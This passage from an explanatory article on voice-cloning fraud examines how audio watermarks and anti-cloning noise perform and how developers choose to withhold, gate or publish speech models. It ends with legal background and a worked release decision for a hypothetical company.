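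AudioSeal can also hide a 16-bit message, a string of 16 ones and zeros that might identify the version of the model. The message provides a simple way to see how watermark errors work. If the bits read from an unmarked clip are random, all 16 will match a given message only once in 65,536 clips. Insisting on a perfect match would miss many marked clips that a phone line had damaged, so an operator might accept a few wrong bits:

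| Bits that must match | Unmarked clips wrongly matched | Marked clips recognised if 5% of bits are corrupted | If 20% are corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 1 in 65,536 | 44% | 3% |
| At least 15 | 1 in 3,855 | 81% | 14% |
| At least 14 | 1 in 478 | 96% | 35% |
| At least 12 | 1 in 26 | 99.9% | 80% |

The corruption rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that errors in different bits are independent. A perfect-match rule would produce about 150 false alarms on the imaginary bank's 10 million calls, compared with about 100,000 from the detector with a 1% false-alarm rate. Allowing up to two wrong bits would raise the number from 150 to about 21,000. A longer message can reduce both kinds of error, but the software has to fit it into the same few seconds of speech.

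Tracing a clip to a customer is harder than tracing it to a company. Suppose a company gives each of its 10,000 customers a different 16-bit code. Even if all 16 bits had to match, about 15% of unmarked clips would match some customer's code by chance, and the company might accuse an innocent person. The company would need much longer codes or evidence from its logs.

### What survives a phone call

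Compression tends to damage watermarks because codecs save space largely by discarding sound that people won't notice, and a good watermark is made of such sound. A traditional phone line also removes any part of the mark at high frequencies. Playing a clip through a loudspeaker into another phone adds echo and noise from the room.

Training watermarking systems on distorted clips helps watermarks survive some distortions, but not all. In *A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms*, Özer, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested four systems on speech, music and other sounds distorted by compression, background noise and echo. Neural codecs were the hardest condition, even for systems trained on them. These codecs aren't designed to preserve a signal that contributes nothing to the voice.

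A larger study, *SoK: How Robust Is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (Wen, Innuganti and colleagues, 2025), tested nine watermarking systems against 22 kinds of distortion in 109 settings. None survived them all. That is a severe standard, since a system could fail in one extreme setting and still work on most phone calls, but deliberate attempts to remove a watermark often succeed.

A bank would learn more from a narrower test in which it set the false-alarm rate in advance, played watermarked clips over its own landline, mobile and internet connections, and counted how many watermarks its software still detected.

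### When no watermark is found

A detected watermark is good evidence that at least part of a clip came from a particular generator, if false matches are rare and nobody has copied the mark onto a real recording. It is not evidence of fraud, since some genuine customers speak through a synthetic voice.

The absence of a watermark shows almost nothing about whether a caller's voice is synthetic. The caller may be human, the generator may not add a watermark, or the phone line may have destroyed it. Anyone who runs a model with open weights can also leave the watermark out.

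If one payment request in 1,000 comes from a clone and the bank can detect a watermark in 30% of those calls, finding no watermark lowers the chance that the caller is a clone only from 0.10% to 0.07%. A bank that displayed "no watermark found" as a green tick would give its staff false confidence, and a criminal could get the tick just by using a generator without a watermark the bank can detect.

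### Adding noise to your own recordings

People can also try to make their recordings harder to clone before posting them, using software that adds faint noise designed to mislead a cloning system's speaker encoder. The recording still sounds like the same person to a listener, but the encoder produces an embedding closer to someone else's, so the clone has the wrong voice.

Yu, Zhai and Zhang (2023) reported in *AntiFake* that their tool, which adds noise to recordings to hinder voice cloning, protected more than 95% of them against five synthesisers. In *De-AntiFake* (2025), Fan, Chen and colleagues tested this kind of protection against attempts to remove it. They found that existing cleaning methods neutralised much of the noise, but clones made from cleaned recordings were still worse than those made from unprotected ones.

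The noise also has to work against future synthesisers, because a video posted today may stay online for years. A single unprotected clip can make the rest of the effort pointless.

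## How developers decide whether to release a speech model

The safeguards in a cloning product work only while the company runs the software. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can use the model without a consent check or a log, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Some developers have kept their models private, some have sold access under conditions, and others have published everything. Several have changed their minds within a year or two.

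### Models that companies kept back

Adobe never sold VoCo, the voice-editing program it demonstrated in 2016. Critics warned that people would use it to forge recordings and defeat voice logins, but Adobe later described it as a research prototype that it had never meant to release. VoCo is therefore a weak example of a company withholding a model for safety. About two and a half years after the demonstration, in 2019, a Belgian master's student released a free equivalent, publishing code and trained networks based on Google's system for cloning a voice from five seconds of audio.

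Meta's Voicebox could match a voice from two seconds of audio. In *Introducing Voicebox* (2023), Meta said it would not publish the model or code "because of the potential risks of misuse". It did publish samples and a paper, *Voicebox*, by Le, Vyas and colleagues, which describes how the model learns to fill in missing speech from a text and the surrounding audio. F5-TTS, the best-known free model built on the same technique, appeared in October 2024.

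Microsoft has kept VALL-E 2, its 2024 successor to VALL-E, as a research project. Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* still stated in July 2026 that the company had no plans to put the model into a product or widen public access. It lists impersonation and the spoofing of voice identification as possible misuses, but does not explicitly give them as the reason. It also says that any real-world version should include a way to confirm the speaker's approval and a detector for speech generated by the model.

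OpenAI withheld only part of Voice Engine, which copies a voice from 15 seconds of audio. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the model had powered ChatGPT's voices since September 2023, using recordings of professional actors. The public could not add voices of their own. The company had planned to admit 100 developers in March 2024 and had already set prices, according to BGR, but postponed the launch. OpenAI instead announced a preview for a few partners in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), citing the potential for misuse in an election year.

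How long withholding a model kept its capability out of circulation depends on which other model counts as comparable. Before Meta announced Voicebox, free models could already clone a voice from a short sample. One of them, YourTTS, was Meta's baseline and got 10.9% of words wrong when speaking across languages, against 5.2% for Voicebox. F5-TTS used a method much closer to Voicebox's, but its clones almost never fooled listeners in the test by Baroudi and colleagues. Clones from Qwen3-TTS, published in January 2026, fooled them more often.

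| Withheld model | Announced | Time until F5-TTS | Time until Qwen3-TTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voicebox | June 2023 | 16 months | 31 months |
| Voice Engine | March 2024 | 7 months | 22 months |
| VALL-E 2 | June 2024 | 4 months | 19 months |

Nobody outside these companies has compared the withheld models with the free ones, so neither column reliably measures the delay. If VALL-E 2 did match human recordings, as Microsoft reported for two collections of read speech, it may have taken a year and a half for a free model to equal it.

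OpenAI hoped society would use the time to prepare. Its first recommendation in March 2024 was to phase out voice authentication for access to bank accounts and other sensitive information. Sixteen months later, HMRC introduced voice login on its main income tax line.

### Services that approve the customer or the voice

After initially withholding voice cloning, OpenAI announced wider access in December 2025 to Custom Voices, which copy a voice from a recording, but only for approved customers (Salama, 2025, in *Updates for developers building with voice*). By October 2026 an approved organisation could create up to 20 such voices. For each one, the speaker must record a consent sentence, and the voice in that recording must match the voice in the sample (OpenAI). Everyone who records in English reads the same published sentence, which gives less protection than a new random one, so the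 approval of customers is a more important safeguard than the consent recording.

ChatGPT still offers only preset voices. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes safeguards to stop its current voice model from imitating a real person, and the company added a watermark three weeks after launch.

Google made voice cloning more widely available in September 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* that Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS copies a voice from 30 seconds of audio after checking a spoken consent recording against the sample. Google watermarks all speech the model generates and attaches signed metadata to cloned voices. xAI offers custom voices only in the United States, except in Illinois. xAI gives no reason for excluding Illinois, but the state requires companies to get written consent before collecting a voiceprint and lets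 individuals sue if they don't.

Some developers release most of a model but withhold the part that copies voices. Mistral AI, a French company, did this in March 2026 with Voxtral TTS, which can clone a voice from three seconds of audio. *Voxtral TTS* (Liu, 2026) reports that native speakers in listening tests preferred the model's cloned speech to that of a fast ElevenLabs model in 68.4% of comparisons. The public weights include 20 preset voices but not the encoder needed to clone a voice from a new recording, according to *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, vLLM's guide to running the model.

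Safety may not have been Mistral's motive for withholding the encoder. Mistral AI's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603* gives no safety reason for the omission and directs people who want other voices to the company's own platform. Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* reports that Mistral also dropped the permissive licence of its earlier speech models and charges for commercial use. Withholding the encoder protects that income as well as the public, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more to Mistral.

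### Models anyone can download

Kyutai, a research laboratory in Paris, went from partial to full publication in six months. In July 2025 it released a text-to-speech model without the network that copies voices, "to prevent abuse" (Kyutai, 2025). In January 2026 it released Pocket TTS, which clones the voice in any recording on the user's own computer. The model is small enough to run about six times faster than real time on two cores of a laptop processor. To download it, people must share their contact details and accept terms that forbid cloning without consent and fraudulent calls (Kyutai's *Pocket TTS*), but a criminal can do both under a false name. Kyutai hasn't explained the change in its published announcements.

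Zyphra attached even fewer conditions to ZONOS3-Mini in November 2026. *ZONOS3-Mini* lists support for 43 languages, voice cloning from a sample of five to ten seconds, and a licence that allows commercial use.

Microsoft is the clearest case of a company trying to undo a release. On 25 August 2025, 14 months after refusing to release VALL-E 2, it published VibeVoice, which can produce 90 minutes of conversation between four speakers. It removed the code on 5 September. Microsoft said in *VibeVoice* (2025) that it had found the tool "used in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but did not describe those uses, so the episode is not evidence of fraud.

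The withdrawal did little to limit access to the model. According to *vibevoice-models*, a page that redistributes the files, a volunteer had saved the largest version the day before, and other people put the missing code back online. Microsoft's own page still linked to the weights of a smaller version in May 2026. The redistributors list three safeguards (a spoken disclaimer, a watermark and a log of requests) and describe them all as built into the weights. That can't be true of the log, since a company doesn't receive requests people make on their own computers. The list also doesn't include a check that the speaker has agreed to the use of their voice, which Microsoft had considered necessary for VALL-E 2.

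In December 2025 Microsoft published another open speech model, which was smaller and faster and came with a set of voices that the company supplied.

### How much harm one more model adds

Developers who publish a cloning model usually defend the release by saying that criminals can already get one. On that argument, the relevant measure is the added risk, which is the fraud that happens with the release minus the fraud that would have happened without it.

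Suppose criminals make 1,000 cloned calls a month and 2% of them succeed. A new model appears that is easier to use and more convincing. Some callers switch to it, and people who had found the older software too difficult use it to make 100 extra calls.

| | Calls | Success rate | Frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: existing models | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| After: existing models | 600 | 2% | 12 |
| After: new model | 500 | 3% | 15 |
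| After: total | 1,100 | | 27 |

Counting the crimes committed with a speech model overstates the effect of releasing it, because some would have happened anyway. If criminals commit 15 frauds with a new model but would have committed eight of them without it, its release adds only seven. If the model were no easier to use and no more convincing than its rivals, criminals might use it for hundreds of calls while it added no fraud.

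The same reasoning can justify too many releases. If each of ten successive releases raises fraud by 5%, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, yet fraud ends up 63% higher. The baseline also consists of other developers' choices. A company that publishes because a rival will do so next month makes the technology available a month earlier and gives the next company the same excuse.

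No developer can fill in the table with real numbers, because complaint figures don't separate voice clones from other uses of AI, let alone identify the software. Developers can, however, measure what a model does better than the free alternatives, and this can vary a lot by language. In July 2025 Kyutai compared how closely several systems, including its own, matched a speaker's voice, on a scale up to 100. In English its model scored 77.1, below the 82.5 of a free model called CSM, so withholding the cloning network did very little to protect English speakers. Withholding it probably protected French speakers more, because Kyutai's model scored 78.7 in French, while the only free rival with a French result scored 61.1 and got about one word in seven wrong.

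### The case for publishing

People who lose their speech have the most to gain from cloning. In OpenAI's preview, doctors cloned the voice of a young woman with a brain tumour from a video she had recorded for a school project, so that she could use it again. Microsoft suggests similar uses for people with aphasia, a language disorder often caused by stroke, or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually paralyses the muscles used to speak. In February 2026 Kyutai released an online demonstration of a dialogue assistant for people with ALS.

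These examples support access to cloning more clearly than they support open weights, since the young patient got her voice through a gated programme. But OpenAI's present rules would exclude someone in her position unless staff made an exception, because the speaker has to read a consent sentence aloud and the request fails if the speaker departs from the script. A model on the patient's own laptop has no such rule, works without an internet connection and won't disappear if a company closes its service. Gated services could remove the first advantage by letting clinics vouch for patients instead of requiring the spoken sentence.

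A second argument for openness is that it could help speakers of small languages. One of OpenAI's partners used Voice Engine to train community health workers in Swahili and in Sheng, a mixed language popular in Kenya. Commercial services tend to favour languages with many paying customers, whereas open weights let a university or a group of speakers add their own. So far, though, a closed product has the widest coverage. Google offers more than 100 languages and dialects, compared with 43 for ZONOS3-Mini and nine for Voxtral. The strongest evidence for openness here would be a free model that speakers had extended to a language no company served.

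Open weights also help people who build detectors, because detectors do badly on synthesisers absent from their training data. With the weights, builders can generate as much speech as they like, in any accent and over any phone line. They could also train detectors without the weights if the developer shared clips. Meta trained a detector on Voicebox's output without publishing the model, and it could have given the same clips to others. Open weights are more useful to researchers whom a developer would overlook or prefer to exclude.

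### The case for holding back

The most common argument for restraint is that an easy-to-use tool would help the many would-be criminals who can't install research software. That argument has weakened, because the websites that Consumer Reports tested already gave criminals with no technical skill a choice of tools, and open models have become easier to install. In October 2026 the programmer Armin Ronacher cloned voices with Qwen3-TTS for a game he was making with his children, and he suggested that readers could point their AI agent at his instructions (Ronacher, 2026, in *Custom Voices With Qwen3-TTS*). If agents can do the installation, a model that is hard to install is little safer than one that is easy to install.

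Developers have a stronger reason to withhold a model if it would give criminals new abilities than if it would only make existing ones more convenient. Ronacher found no documented way to tell a cloned voice in Qwen3-TTS to whisper or sound sad. A free model that could make any cloned voice sob on request would give scammers who fake distress an ability they may not have now. Good live voice conversion would help criminals more, because it lets a caller answer unexpected questions, but no well-documented fraud case shows that criminals used it. It isn't clear whether that is because the tools are still too hard to use or because a short, prepared message works well enough.

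Adding a language to a speech model can expose people whom voice cloning had not reached. Their relatives may not have heard any warnings, and their banks may never have tested a detector in that language. The limited evidence on detectors is mildly reassuring, because their accuracy has fallen less with a change of language than with a change of synthesiser, but this evidence does not cover human listeners.

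The point about removable safeguards is the hardest to answer. A developer can add a watermark, a blocklist of public figures or a spoken disclaimer to an open model, but users can turn them off. Watermarks and disclaimers will still label the output of honest users, which has some value for broadcasters and platforms, but developers should give all three safeguards almost no weight when estimating fraud.

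Publication is also the only choice that can't be reversed. OpenAI could expand access to its cloning tool after watching its use for 21 months, and could still suspend a customer at any time. Microsoft, which published its model, had only 11 days to watch. This difference favours restricting access at first when the added risk is uncertain, provided that the developer sets a date to reconsider. Otherwise a decision not to release a model "at this time" can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

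### The law in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can recognise it as artificial. The marking must be as effective and robust as is technically feasible. The duty started on 2 August 2026 for new systems. In May, EU negotiators agreed to give systems already on the market until 2 December, so on that timetable it now covers both. Companies that breach it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

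Free and open-source systems are exempt from much of the Act but not from this duty. It is less clear how the duty applies to someone who publishes only model weights, because the article addresses providers of systems. In either case, the duty governs what the provider releases. It does not stop a criminal from running an unmarked copy or require anyone to verify a speaker's consent.

The United States has no comparable federal duty. Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* notes that the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone services, made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal in February 2024. The commission did so by ruling that an existing law on artificial voices covers them, so callers may still use them with the recipient's prior consent. The ruling binds callers, not the companies that make the software.

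Two federal proposals would go further. In 2024 the FTC proposed making companies liable for supplying a tool that they know, or have reason to know, someone will use for impersonation, but it does not appear to have adopted the rule. The NO FAKES Act, reintroduced in Congress in 2025, would give everyone a right over digital replicas of their voice and make companies liable for products designed mainly to produce unauthorised ones. Congress does not appear to have passed it.

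States have passed their own laws. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice against imitation and allows claims against anyone who distributes software whose primary purpose is to produce a voice without authorisation. A general text-to-speech model probably falls outside that wording, and the developer of a cloning model could argue that most of its users have consent. California's AI Transparency Act, postponed to August 2026, requires providers of generators with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in the audio and offer a free tool to check for it. Most small open models will never have that many users on a service their developer runs.

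It is still unsettled whether Section 230 shields developers from claims over cloned speech, as the dispute about Speechify shows. A developer in 2026 can comply with most of these laws by marking its output, and it still largely decides for itself whether to publish a model.

### Working through a release

Suppose that a company called Larch has finished a model that clones a voice from five seconds of audio in 30 languages. Four of those languages have no good free cloning model. The model can also convert live speech with a delay of 150 milliseconds, and it runs on an ordinary laptop. Before choosing, Larch should be able to answer six questions:

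| Question | Evidence | Favours publishing | Favours gating or withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can free models already do this? | Blind listening tests against the best free model in each language, over a phone line | Listeners accept its clones no more often | They accept them much more often |
| How much skill does it take? | Timed trials with untrained people, with and without an AI agent | As long as with existing tools | Minutes instead of hours |
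| Can a caller hold a conversation with it? | Test calls with interruptions and unexpected questions | Prepared speech only | Fluent live conversion |
| Can detectors catch it? | Miss rates at fixed thresholds, after detector builders have had samples | Few misses | Many misses even after retraining |
| Does the safety case depend on features that users can switch off? | Review by an outside team | No | Yes |
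| Who benefits, and do they need the weights? | Trials with speech clinics and language groups | They need to adapt it or use it offline | A hosted service would do |

Larch starts with the detectors because that work takes longest. Eight weeks before the planned release date, it generates 20,000 clips from consenting speakers. The clips cover every language and include crying and shouting, which existing collections mostly lack. Larch sends the clips through phone lines and calling apps, and records real speech from the same people under the same conditions for comparison. It gives most of the material to detector builders and holds back the material from some speakers for testing.

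Suppose the detectors miss 45% of the test clones at first and 4% after retraining, with no rise in false alarms. That is a good result, but Larch also asks the builders to retest on older synthesisers, since Nguyen and colleagues found that retraining can make a detector worse at catching clones made with them. Larch then waits until banks have installed the updates, because the retrained detectors protect no one until they are in use. Sharing samples this way carries little risk, as the clips don't let anyone clone a new voice, and it would be worth doing even if Larch never published the model.

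In the listening tests, people accept 34% of Larch's English clones as real, compared with 33% for the best free model. The results are similar in 25 other languages. In the remaining four languages, people accept 35% of Larch's clones and 8% of those from the best free alternative. No free tool matches Larch's live conversion, and untrained testers take about as long to set it up as they do existing models.

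On this evidence, Larch could reasonably publish text-to-speech for the 26 languages, where it would give criminals little they don't already have. It should offer live conversion only to approved customers. For the other four languages, it could publish preset voices and provide cloning as a service, with an exception that lets clinics enrol patients who can't read a consent sentence. Other people may eventually add the missing languages to the published model, so the restriction would protect people only temporarily. Larch should warn banks and consumer groups in countries where those four languages are spoken that this could happen, and review the restriction in six months or when a free equivalent appears.

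Different answers would change the decision. If free models already matched Larch's in all 30 languages and in live conversion, restricting access would inconvenience honest users and protect almost nobody. If detectors still missed 45% of the clones after eight weeks with the samples, Larch should delay publication even in English, but only if someone were working on improving detection. If the model were far better than every free rival, worked live and escaped detection, Larch should limit it to a few supervised partners, such as hospitals, where staff know whose voice they are copying.
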